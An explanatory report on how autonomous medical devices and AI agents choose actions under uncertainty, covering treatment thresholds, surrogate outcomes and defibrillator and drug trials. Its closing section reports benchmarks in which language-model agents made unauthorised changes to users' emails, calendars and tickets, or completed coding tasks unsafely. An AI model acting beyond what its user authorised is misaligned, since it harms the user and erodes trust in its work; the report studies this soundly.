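# How an autonomous system should act when it cannot be sure its action will work

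## What the system has to decide, and what it can be uncertain about

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include an implanted defibrillator that shocks a failing heart, a driverless car, and a software agent that runs commands on someone's computer. Medicine is adding more such systems. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state had approved an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, rank clinical systems by how much authority they have, and place a "delegation boundary" at the point where a system may act without a clinician authorising that particular case. Past that boundary, the system has to choose an action even when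 it cannot tell whether the action will work.

A system that monitors a patient and can give a drug may get readings that suggest a dangerous condition but do not prove it. The drug helps some patients who have the condition and fails in others, and nobody knows exactly how often it works. The system must still decide whether to give the drug or hold off.

A device of this sort exists, though researchers have so far tested it only in animals. *An autonomous implantable device for the prevention of death from opioid overdose* (Ciatti, Vázquez-Guardado and colleagues, 2024) describes an implant about three-quarters the size of a pacemaker that releases naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose. Opioids kill by suppressing breathing, often when the person is alone. A light sensor under the skin estimates the tissue's oxygen level, and every ten seconds the software compares four quantities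 from the signal with set limits. If all four stay past their limits for 30 seconds, a warning appears on the user's phone. If the user does not respond within ten seconds, the device releases the drug and calls for help. During sleep, the device waits 60 seconds before the warning, because sleep apnoea also lowers oxygen.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The implant infers an overdose from measurements of light, so it can be uncertain about the present situation. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) calls this state uncertainty. When Ciatti and colleagues ran the detector for 24 hours on a healthy pig, all four quantities crossed their limits together several times, but never for long enough to trigger a warning. That is encouraging, though the test covered only one pig on one day. On the road, the same kind of uncertainty arises when an obstruction hides a pedestrian, an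 example from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

The system can also be uncertain about what its action will do. Bradley and Drechsler point out that a person who takes an umbrella into the rain may still get wet, because the wind turns it inside out or the fabric has holes. Similarly, fentanyl is so potent that one dose of naloxone often does not revive the person, which is why one version of the implant can inject twice. An action's efficacy, written q, is the probability that it brings about its intended outcome in a case that needs the action.

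A doubtful q can reflect chance, lack of knowledge, or both. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a car. The same force applied repeatedly to the same car will not produce the same speed each time, and more data will not remove this chance variation. If the car's mass is known only to be between 950 and 1,050 kg, the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and weighing the car would resolve it. A drug usually involves both kinds. A larger trial gives a more precise estimate of the share of patients who respond, but it doesn't show whether the next patient will respond.

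The system can also be uncertain about what the people affected want. A drug may save a patient's life but leave them confused for months, which some patients would accept and others would not. Asking them may not settle the question. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that a person with enough time could in principle specify their own preferences exactly, but that a person with almost no time is unsure which specification is right. Someone with ten seconds to answer on a phone is in the second position. Bradley and Drechsler argue that someone choosing between the violin and fencing has no existing preference to discover, because the choice itself will shape their tastes. If they are right, some of this uncertainty would remain however many questions the system asked.

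Last, the probabilities themselves may be in doubt. Bradley and Drechsler compare a coin that someone has tossed a thousand times and found fair with a coin of unknown bias. A person might say the chance of heads is one half for either coin, but only the first estimate is based on evidence. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity, and it leaves the system without a single calculation of what to expect. The system faces ambiguity with a drug that nobody has tried in patients of this age or alongside their other medicines. Small errors in the probabilities matter because, as Badings and colleagues note, the best course of action is usually very sensitive to them. Several rules exist for choosing under ambiguity, and they can lead to different choices.

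Other authors classify uncertainty differently. Stanford HAI's list includes uncertainty about how others will respond, which this report counts as uncertainty about what the action will do. For example, if a car brakes, the reaction of the driver behind is one of the effects of braking. No such list covers the possibility that nobody thought of. Bradley and Drechsler treat that as a separate kind of uncertainty, and point out that adding an entry for "anything else" does not help much, because neither its probability nor its result is known.

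### Why doubt about the action does not come apart from the rest

This report is about uncertainty over what an action will do. That uncertainty is hard to study alone, by assuming the diagnosis and the patient's wishes are known and asking only how well the drug works, because the same outcome can have different explanations. If the system gives the drug and the patient does not improve, either the drug failed or the patient never had the condition. If the patient does improve, the drug may have worked, or the patient may have been about to recover anyway.

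The decision depends on the treatment effect, which is the difference between what happens with the action and what would have happened without it. Only one of the two happens in any given patient, so nobody observes the difference directly. Bradley and Drechsler give the example of a traveller at a fork in an unfamiliar road who goes right because he believes the left fork is a dead end, and so never finds out whether it is.

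Doubt about an action can sometimes, but not always, be reduced to doubt about the situation by describing the situation in more detail. If we know the wind, the angle of the rain and the state of the fabric, we can work out whether an umbrella will keep its owner dry. Presumably something in a patient's body likewise explains why a drug fails. Bradley and Drechsler give two reasons why this approach does not always work. The world may not be deterministic, in which case no description of the present fixes the result. Even if it is, nobody can list and weigh every condition that matters.

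A cleverer version defines the situation by the result instead of using a list, as in "a patient whom this drug would cure". The action then has a certain effect in each situation, but the system may have no good basis for assigning a probability to that situation, so mild uncertainty about the drug becomes ambiguity about the patient. Another option is to describe the result so loosely that it is certain ("the patient will have received treatment"), but then nobody can say how much it is worth. Bradley and Drechsler compare these changes to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, and suggest that "in a very rough sense, total uncertainty is conserved".

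That is only an analogy, and it perhaps undersells the cleverer version. Causal inference relies on much the same redefinition. A trial can estimate how much a drug raises the share of patients who recover, even though it cannot identify which patients the drug would cure. Still, the warning applies to real designs. If an engineer gives a system a careful probability of disease but has it assume the drug always works when the disease is present, the doubt about the drug remains and is harder to see.

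### The choices, including doing nothing

With this much in doubt, giving the drug and withholding it are not the only options. The system can:

- act, by giving the drug now;
- do nothing, and leave the patient untreated;
- wait for a set time and look again, as the implant does for its 30 seconds;
- find out more, by running a test or asking the user;
- take a small trial step, such as part of the dose, and watch the response;
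- defer, which means passing this particular decision to a person;
- go to a fallback state, the condition a system moves to when it cannot continue safely, such as a car stopped out of traffic.

*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* sets out three options for doctors who suspect tuberculosis: treat without testing, neither treat nor test, or test first. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, adds abstention and "safe" actions to the choices of an automated system. A safe action guarantees a certain level of utility in every situation compatible with what the system has observed, but it never achieves the best result. Simeone gives two ways to score abstention. One penalizes the system for declining to act, and the other credits it with whatever the eventual decision achieves. The second seems fairer when a person is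 ready to take over, and it also shows when deferring is a poor choice because that person is asleep or too slow.

Some systems have no safe action to fall back on. A car can often pull over, but if the implant switches itself off during an overdose, the overdose continues.

Doing nothing also has consequences, which the system should weigh against those of acting. In the pigs that Ciatti and colleagues studied, fentanyl doses above 10 micrograms per kilogram caused severe oxygen shortage within three minutes. In one animal, the software detected the first signs 37 seconds after the injection and issued its warning at 67 seconds. If the user is given another ten seconds to reply, a little over 100 of the 180 seconds remain when the antidote starts to flow.

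Doctors make the same comparison when they decide whether to treat a patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* weighs the toxicity of treatment against the progress of the untreated disease, and notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis, however, before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

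### Expected utility and policy

To compare such different choices the system needs a common scale. Expected utility provides one: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, then add. The statistician Leonard Savage explained the idea with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and does not know whether the sixth is rotten. Suppose the sixth egg has a 90% chance of being good, each egg in the omelette is worth one point, a rotten egg ruins everything, and washing an extra saucer costs 0.2 points. Then:

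Break the egg into the bowl: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4

Break it into a saucer first: 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 5.7

Throwing the egg away yields 5 points whatever its condition, so the saucer is the best choice. Using the saucer is a way to find out more before committing. If the chance of a good egg were 99%, the bowl would be better, with an expected 5.94 points compared with 5.79 for the saucer.

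The cook has an easier problem than the drug-giving system, because the cook knows exactly what breaking an egg does. When the system treats a patient who has the condition, the treatment can succeed or fail. The value of q sets the weight on each result, so an error in q directly affects the total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and lists four major challenges to it, including imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Simeone shows how aversion to risk can change which action is chosen. Instead of averaging, a cautious system can rate each action by the utility it reaches with, say, at least 95% probability. Someone has to choose which measure to use before the actions can be compared. On the cautious measure, the bowl scores 0, the saucer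 4.8 and throwing the egg away 5, so a cautious cook with the same egg and the same probabilities throws it away.

In an automated system, people usually make that choice in advance by writing a policy, which is a rule for which action to take in each situation. Since the true situation is hidden, the rule has to work from what the system observes. Badings and colleagues distinguish policies that use only the current state from those that also use the history. The implant's policy uses history, because only an unbroken run of bad readings triggers it. Its designers chose the periods of 30, 60 and ten seconds before any overdose, and the same periods apply on every healthy day. A longer delay would reduce false alarms but also make the rescue later when someone needs it. Designers therefore need to judge a policy over all the occasions on which it will run.

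### Where the ideas come from

Most of this theory predates autonomous systems. In the 1940s Abraham Wald recast statistics as a choice among actions, each with a possible loss. Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, using their own probabilities. He thought the method had limits, and wrote that planning even a picnic by considering every contingency was "utterly beyond our power". Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, at Harvard Business School, turned the theory into working methods, including ways to calculate what a piece of information is worth before obtaining it.

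Medical decision analysis adopted the approach in the 1970s. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea of a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile, to a 1975 article by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Causal inference grew largely out of the statistics of experiments and provides the methods for estimating treatment effects. Control engineering contributed feedback, in which a machine acts, measures the result and corrects itself, along with techniques for estimating a hidden state from noisy sensors.

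## Setting the threshold for acting

Suppose a system monitors a patient for a condition and can give a drug to treat it. If the patient has the condition and goes untreated, the loss is 100 points. Giving the drug always causes a loss of 10 points from side effects. From its readings, the system estimates that the patient has the condition with probability p = 0.3. If the patient does have it, the drug works with probability q, and when it works it prevents the whole 100-point loss.

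Withholding the drug has an expected loss of 100 × p, which is 30 points. Giving it costs 10 points for certain, plus 100 if the patient has the condition and the drug fails:

Expected loss without the drug: 100 × p

Expected loss with the drug: 10 + 100 × p × (1 − q)

Gain from treating: 100 × p × q − 10

The system should therefore treat when 100 × p × q exceeds 10. Treating lowers the expected loss from 30 points to 25 if q is 0.5, but raises it to 31 if q is 0.3. The action threshold, the value that p has to exceed, is 10 / (100 × q).

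| Efficacy q | Action threshold for p | Gain from treating at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | +20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | +5 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −7 |

An engineer who assumed the drug always works would set the threshold at 0.1. If q is actually 0.5, the system would then treat a patient whose p is 0.15, at an expected loss of 2.5 points. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) derives the general result that the threshold is higher when both the diagnosis and the treatment are in doubt than when only one is, and the difference can be substantial.

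If q is below 0.1, even a certain diagnosis does not justify the drug. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites a similar case, a trial in ovarian cancer, as a warning for medical AI. A rise in the blood marker CA-125 showed early that the cancer had returned, but starting chemotherapy because of that rise did not lengthen survival.

### When q is itself uncertain

Now suppose that the evidence conflicts, and q is either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Treating loses 7 points in the first case and gains 17 in the second. The average is a gain of 5, the same as when q is known to be 0.5. Because the gain rises linearly with q, a single, final choice depends only on the mean of q. Learning q first could still help considerably, since the system would withhold the drug if q turned out to be 0.1. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and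 Felder, 2022) describes the same practice in medicine, in which a decision maker who is indifferent to ambiguity takes a weighted average of the probabilities in the literature.

This works only if p and q are independent, meaning that evidence that changes one estimate would not also change the other. Suppose one of two equally likely strains of an infection is going around. If it is the first strain, infection is common and resistant to the drug, with p at 0.5 and q at 0.1. If it is the second, infection is rarer and easy to treat, with p at 0.1 and q at 0.9. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.5, but the product of p and q averages 0.07 instead of 0.15, and treating now loses 3 points. A system that stored only the two averages would still give the drug.

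The calculation also assumes that the points already reflect any attitude to risk. Sevim and Felder explain why risk aversion can either raise or lower the threshold. If the drug always works but the diagnosis is uncertain, treating loses 10 points for sure, while withholding loses either 0 or 100, so a risk-averse doctor treats more readily. If the diagnosis is certain but the drug may not work, withholding loses 100 points for sure, while treating loses either 10 or 110, so the same doctor treats less readily. The worked example involves both doubts, so its designer could not tell from an instruction to "be cautious" which way to move the threshold.

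### The thresholds of Pauker and Kassirer

The rule is a version of the one in Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 article. They compared the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, B, with the net harm of treating one who does not, H. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out, the expected utilities of treating and withholding are equal when:

p × B = (1 − p) × H

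Solving for p gives a threshold of H / (H + B). In the worked example, H is 10. At a q of 0.5, B is the 50 points of expected loss that the drug prevents minus the 10 points of side effects, so B is 40 and the threshold is 10 / 50, or 0.2. For any q, H and B add up to 100 × q, so the formula becomes 10 / (100 × q) again. It is easy to forget that B is a net figure and enter 50 instead of 40. That lowers the threshold to 0.17, and some patients would then get the drug even though its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit.

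In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) rearrange the formula for cases where nobody can quantify the harms. They use p to calculate how many times worse under-treating must be than over-treating to justify treatment, which is (1 − p) / p. At a p of 0.3, the answer is 2.3. In the worked example, the ratio is 4 (40 to 10) when q is 0.5, which is high enough to act. When q is 0.3, B falls to 20 and the ratio to 2, which is too low. Nixon and colleagues apply the method to a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and whose chance of developing symptoms is about 6%. Under-treating would have to be about 16 times worse than over-treating to justify treatment. They doubt that it is, and would watch and wait.

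*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a diagnostic test to the choice, which replaces the single threshold with a "testing" threshold and a higher "test-treatment" threshold. The doctor should test only between the two. Below the testing threshold, even a positive result would not justify treatment, so the doctor should withhold it without testing. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat at once, because a negative result would not be reassuring enough to justify withholding treatment.

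Suppose the system in the worked example has a test that detects 90% of patients with the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If q is 0.5 and the test has no downside, the testing threshold is 0.03 and the test-treatment threshold is 0.69. If the test causes delay or discomfort worth 2 points, the range for testing shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.54. The patient at 0.3 should have the test either way. However, the test only informs the system about p, so the drug may still fail in half of the patients who test positive.

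Both thresholds are lower for sicker patients. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, report thresholds that South African researchers inferred from doctors' decisions on hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The decisions implied that doctors would treat a stable hospital patient without a test only if the probability of tuberculosis was above 97%, but would treat an unstable one if it was above 23%.

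### Where the figures come from, and how errors show

Most of what is known about q and side effects comes from trials. If a trial's main outcome is death from any cause, the result already includes deaths the drug causes, as *Development and evaluating multimarker models for guiding treatment decisions* points out. If the outcome measures only the benefit, someone has to decide how large a benefit would make up for the harms it leaves out.

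That decision is a value judgment, and one way to make it is to ask a group. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, postgraduate students, most of them doctors, listed every harm of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, then divided 100 points among them. The share given to wrong action is the threshold, which would be 20 points in the worked example. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups set the threshold at about 50%, although the students' decisions about hypothetical patients implied 36%. For switching HIV patients to a second-line treatment, one group arrived at 24% and another at 46%. That gap is large enough to reverse the decision for the patient at 0.3.

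Guideline panels also set thresholds, and it is not always clear which harms they considered. A US guideline recommends preventive treatment for healthy women whose five-year risk of breast cancer exceeds 1.7%. By the Pauker-Kassirer formula, this threshold implies that a missed case is about 58 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls it curious that the threshold does not vary with a woman's age or other illnesses, since both may change how much a mistake would harm her. The same paper notes that people commonly act when a probability passes one half, which is appropriate only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

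In the worked example, only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so the units of the points don't matter. At a q of 0.5, treating the patient remains the better choice until the side effects exceed 15% of the cost of the disease. If the side effects actually cost 16 points, or if the untreated condition costs only 60, the drug does more harm than good. No single patient's result would reveal an error in these costs, because a correct threshold also leaves some untreated patients who deteriorate and some healthy ones with side effects. The error would appear only as a pattern across many patients, and someone reading the records could easily mistake it for poor diagnosis.

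*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a case of this. In an earlier study, the consumer service ChatGPT Health had recommended emergency care in only 48% of clear emergencies, while sending about 10% of other cases to hospital unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues gave the same written cases to several language models, including GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service. In separate queries, they asked each model for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation. All the models ranked the cases well. In at least 95% of pairings of an emergency with a non-emergency, each model assigned the emergency the higher probability. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no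 increase in unnecessary referrals.

So an unstated threshold caused a good part of the failure, but not all of it, because even at the same rate of false alarms the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. The researchers also couldn't test the service itself, which had changed by then. Their other finding matters more to anyone building such a system. When the instructions didn't state how serious each kind of error would be, each model behaved as if it had been told, and the implied seriousness varied with the model and how much it reasoned before answering. Stating it moved most models in the right direction, though the Claude models moved less than the instructions required.

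People's probability estimates can also reflect how bad they think an error would be. Nixon and colleagues reanalysed a survey in which 553 practitioners had greatly overestimated the chance of several diseases. They suggest that the practitioners may have reported how inclined they were to act, which would already include their fear of missing a case. On that reading, the answers for pneumonia imply that a missed case is about 16 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, close to the 15 they derived from older research on doctors' attitudes. Nobody has tested the idea directly. If it is right, a designer who takes p from doctors and then applies a low threshold counts the danger of the disease twice.

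### Do physicians follow thresholds?

Physicians seem to respond to benefits and harms in the right direction but to demand more certainty than the formula does. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues tested this in *How do physicians decide to treat* (2014), with 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. Each judged three versions of a case of possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and three of a case of leukaemia that might return. The probability of embolism was always 50%, and only the benefits and harms of treatment changed. All 41 chose to treat the possible embolism when the balance was most favourable, and 16 did when it was least favourable. In the leukaemia case, the number choosing treatment fell from 36 to 8.

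The researchers had told participants the expected-utility threshold before the first version of each case. The probability was above that threshold in all six versions, so treatment had the higher expected utility even in the two where most participants withheld it. Two rival models fitted the answers better, one based on anticipated regret and another that combined regret with calculation. Their better fit is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because both used each participant's own ratings of regret, while the expected-utility model used one set of published figures for everybody.

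The gap is wider in tuberculosis. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which Rwandan clinicians said they would start treatment when the probability of disease was about 52%. The threshold calculated from the same clinicians' estimates of the harms was 2.8%, and the one calculated from published figures was 2.7%. The clinicians evidently knew how dangerous the disease and the drugs were, so they either combined the figures differently or counted something the calculation left out. Adding financial cost and regret raised the calculated threshold to 11.9%, still far below 52%.

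Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, side with the clinicians. They object that at a threshold of 2.7%, most of the people treated would not have tuberculosis, and that this "can hardly be considered a rational course of action". But the threshold already accounts for those people. It is low because the estimated benefit to one patient with tuberculosis is 36 times the harm to one without it, so 36 unnecessary treatments balance one necessary one. The objection is stronger when applied to the estimates of benefit and harm. A calculation based on deaths and illness leaves out the strain on a poor country's clinics, and it may leave out the harm to patients whose real disease goes untreated because everyone assumes they have tuberculosis.

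### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

Another explanation for the gap, from De Rooij and colleagues, is that clinicians seem to count a death from unnecessary treatment more heavily than a death from necessary treatment. Many people share the underlying intuition that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but that doesn't settle whether a designer should build it into an autonomous system. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues include a weight on harm from treatment in their version of the formula, to express a patient's own preferences. If the 10 points of side effects count double, the threshold at a q of 0.5 rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the system no longer treats the patient at 0.3. Any weight above 1.5 is enough to rule out treatment at 0.3.

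Among 1,000 such patients, about 300 have the condition. Treating everyone would cure 150 of them and give all 1,000 the side effects. A designer who chooses a weight of 2 leaves those 150 uncured to spare the others the side effects. Counting side effects double only in patients who did not need the drug lowers the threshold to 0.33, but the system would still withhold the drug because the probability of having the condition is about 0.3.

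One argument for the extra weight is that the system is responsible for the side effects because it gave the drug, whereas the disease would have run its course without any system. This argument is persuasive when applied to a stranger who happens to be carrying the drug. It is weaker for a device that doctors installed to treat the condition, since the patient relies on it and may have given up other protection. It is also weaker because the manufacturer chose the threshold knowing that it would leave some sick patients untreated.

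Consent gives a better reason, at least in some cases. A person is entitled to refuse a drug that would do them good, and an automatic injection removes the chance to refuse. But a patient who accepts an implant after hearing how it will behave has consented to its mistakes, both when it injects the drug unnecessarily and when it fails to inject a needed dose. If that patient would rather risk the disease than the side effects, the calculation should give the side effects more weight because that is the patient's own preference. The argument from consent is strongest for people who never agreed to the risk, such as a pedestrian whom a car might hit while swerving to protect its passenger.

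People may abandon a machine that visibly hurts them, which is the argument from trust. A designer can estimate the size of this effect and count it as a further consequence of acting. If one treatment in fifty led a patient to have the device removed and later lose 100 points as a result, the average loss from each treatment would rise from 10 points to 12. The threshold would rise to 0.24, still well below 0.4. Patients may also lose trust in a device that stays idle while they fall ill.

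The main objection to a general weight is that it makes the decision depend on the default. Suppose a pump is already giving the patient the drug, so stopping it is the action and letting it run is the omission. With harm by acting counted double and q at 0.5, the system should stop the pump only if p is below 0.1, but start it only if p is above 0.4. For the patient with p at 0.3, the system leaves the pump as it was, whether on or off, although the disease, the drug and the odds are the same in both cases.

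*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, mostly small or older ones, for this pattern, using 218 moral dilemmas written in two versions. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will put the deer down only if told to; in the other, the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that answers "no" both times avoids acting in each version but chooses opposite outcomes for the deer. Depending on the model, this happened in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the pattern on average, but made the opposite fault, intervening in both versions, more common. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double inaction and the highest rate of double intervention, at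 23%.

Lee and colleagues call double inaction a bias, which is probably right for a machine with no view on whether killing is worse than letting die. But someone who sincerely believes that it is worse could also answer "no" twice, and the test could not be used to distinguish that person from the machine. That person would also have to accept the result with the pump, and explain to the patient why it was right to continue the drug but not to start it.

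## Choosing the outcome to aim at and tracing the effects that follow

The threshold in the worked example depends on q, which in turn depends on the outcome the designer wants the drug to bring about. Suppose the drug returns the system's readings to normal in 90% of patients with the condition but prevents the 100-point loss in only 50%. A designer who sets q to 0.9 instead of 0.5 gets a threshold of 0.11 instead of 0.20, which is almost as low as if the drug always worked.

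A normal reading here is a surrogate outcome, an easily measured sign used in place of the result people want. Autonomous systems rely on surrogates because they need feedback within seconds or minutes, while survival takes months to observe. Some of the best evidence on what can go wrong comes from randomised trials of defibrillators, which decide by themselves when to give a shock.

### What the defibrillator trials found

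A wearable defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm, sounds an alarm if it detects a dangerous one, and gives a shock unless the wearer presses a button to stop it. *Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018) reports the VEST trial of 2,302 people whose hearts pumped weakly after a recent heart attack. The researchers assigned 1,524 of them to wear the device. Over 90 days, 20 of the 1,524 received an appropriate shock, meaning one for a rhythm that called for it. The shocks corrected the rhythm at first in all 20, but six had died by day 90.

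The device succeeded 20 times out of 20 if success means a corrected rhythm, and 14 times out of 20 if it means survival to 90 days. Neither figure measures the treatment effect, because some of the 14 might have lived without a shock. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) describes a European registry in which 22 patients cancelled 47 impending shocks. In 24 of those episodes, the patient did have a sustained fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers but was well enough to press the button. Trials of longer delays before shocks also suggest that many such rhythms stop on their own.

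VEST did not settle whether the device saves lives. Deaths from arrhythmia, an abnormal heart rhythm, were 1.6% in the device group and 2.4% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Deaths from any cause were 3.1% and 4.9%, but Olgin and colleagues advise treating this result as a chance finding because they compared several outcomes. Death from any cause was originally the main outcome. The researchers replaced it because recruitment was slow and they could not reach the planned 4,506 participants.

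Two earlier trials tested implanted defibrillators, which patients cannot take off. Both enrolled patients within about six weeks of a heart attack. *Prophylactic Use of an Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Hohnloser, Kuck and colleagues, 2004) reports DINAMIT, which followed 674 patients for an average of 30 months. *Defibrillator implantation early after myocardial infarction* (Steinbeck, Andresen and colleagues, 2009) reports IRIS, which followed 898 patients for 37 months.

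| | DINAMIT, implant | DINAMIT, no implant | IRIS, implant | IRIS, no implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 332 | 342 | 445 | 453 |
| Arrhythmic deaths (DINAMIT) or sudden cardiac deaths (IRIS) | 12 | 29 | 27 | 60 |
| All other deaths | 50 | 29 | 89 | 57 |
| Total deaths | 62 | 58 | 116 | 117 |

In the DINAMIT trial, implanted defibrillators more than halved deaths from arrhythmia, but about as many patients died with them as without them. Dorian, Hohnloser and colleagues (2010) reanalysed the data in *Mechanisms Underlying the Lack of Effect of Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy on Mortality* and found that whatever raised a patient's risk of a fatal arrhythmia also raised the risk of dying from other causes. Patients whose implant had treated an arrhythmia died at a rate of 15.1% a year, compared with 5.2% for implant patients who had needed no treatment. The shocks corrected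 the rhythm of badly damaged hearts but did not repair the damage.

That can't be the whole explanation. The implant group in DINAMIT had 17 fewer arrhythmic deaths but 21 more deaths from other causes, so even if every rescued patient had soon died of something else, four deaths would remain unexplained. They could be due to chance, harm from the implant, or mistakes about the cause of death. De Sensi and colleagues call the cause uncertain when nobody saw the person die. Counting all deaths avoids mistakes about cause. Implants do lengthen life when patients receive them months or years after a heart attack, so q for the same shock depends on who receives it and when.

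### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) had a worse result. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, a damaged heart often produces extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs should prevent deaths.

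The trial compared the drugs with a placebo only in patients who had already taken a drug that suppressed their extra beats, so every patient had achieved the surrogate outcome before the comparison began. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, or about five extra deaths for every hundred people treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia but increased them, with 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

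*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, objects that doctors later applied this result to heart conditions the trial had not covered. The objection seems fair, because a surrogate that misleads in one group of patients may be adequate in another, though it still has to be tested there.

A smaller trial shows how deaths can make a surrogate look better. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a comparison of the drug lorcainide with placebo in 95 people who had probably had a heart attack. By the sixth week, nine of the 48 people on the drug had died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. Among the patients still available for a heart recording, severe arrhythmias had occurred in two of 24 on the drug and 13 of 34 on placebo. From these counts, which left out the dead, the researchers concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmia. A monitoring system that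 learns only from patients who are still connected to it would make the same mistake.

### A procedure for choosing the outcome

A designer can guard against these failures by naming the final result, listing every link between the action and that result, and asking which links anyone has tested, and in whom. The final result should include a date. For the wearable defibrillator it could be "alive 90 days later", and VEST provides evidence on most of the links:

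| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The patient is wearing the device | Of the 48 people in the device group who died, 12 were wearing it |
| The device recognises a dangerous rhythm | 20 people had appropriate shocks and nine had inappropriate ones |
| The shock corrects the rhythm | It did so at first in all 20 |
| The rhythm would otherwise have killed the patient | Unknown for any one shock |
| The patient survives afterwards | 14 of the 20 were alive at 90 days |

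An engineer looking only at the third link would find nothing to improve. The first link, patients wearing the device, looks like the weakest, but getting them to wear it more may not be enough. *Prevention of Early Sudden Cardiac Death after Myocardial Infarction* reports that 1.9% of Austrian patients who wore the device faithfully died of arrhythmia, about the same as in VEST. This is weak evidence because the Austrian registry had no control group.

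An action that depends on several steps can be much less reliable than any one of them. If there are five independent steps and each works in 90% of cases, all five work in only 59%. Testing the steps one by one also misses any harm that reaches the patient by another route. In CAST, a designer could have listed every step from fewer extra heartbeats to fewer deaths without noting that the drug itself causes fatal arrhythmias. Only a trial that counted deaths would catch that.

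Such trials are large and slow, as VEST shows, and no system can wait 90 days to find out whether to give a second dose. A reasonable compromise is to let the system use the surrogate from minute to minute and judge its policy by the final result. A surrogate is safest to use when little can happen between it and the final result. Oxygen level is a good guide for the naloxone implant because overdoses kill through lack of oxygen. But naloxone can wear off before the opioid does, so a normal reading ten minutes after the injection does not mean the person is out of danger.

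### Effects beyond the intended outcome

An action can achieve its intended outcome and still do more harm than good through its downstream effects, which are all its other consequences, including later ones and those for other people. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models as software agents on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change they made against what the user had authorised. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also made an unauthorised change, such as editing the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. Across all runs, the rate was 15.2%, rising to 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. The rate was about twice as high for tasks with interdependent items or several tools as for tasks with independent items.

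*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) reports a much wider gap for coding agents, which completed over 95.1% of its tasks but only 37.0% safely. Its tasks were chosen to study unintended harm, so the 37.0% figure doesn't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary work. Both benchmarks still show that task completion is also a surrogate for the intended outcome.

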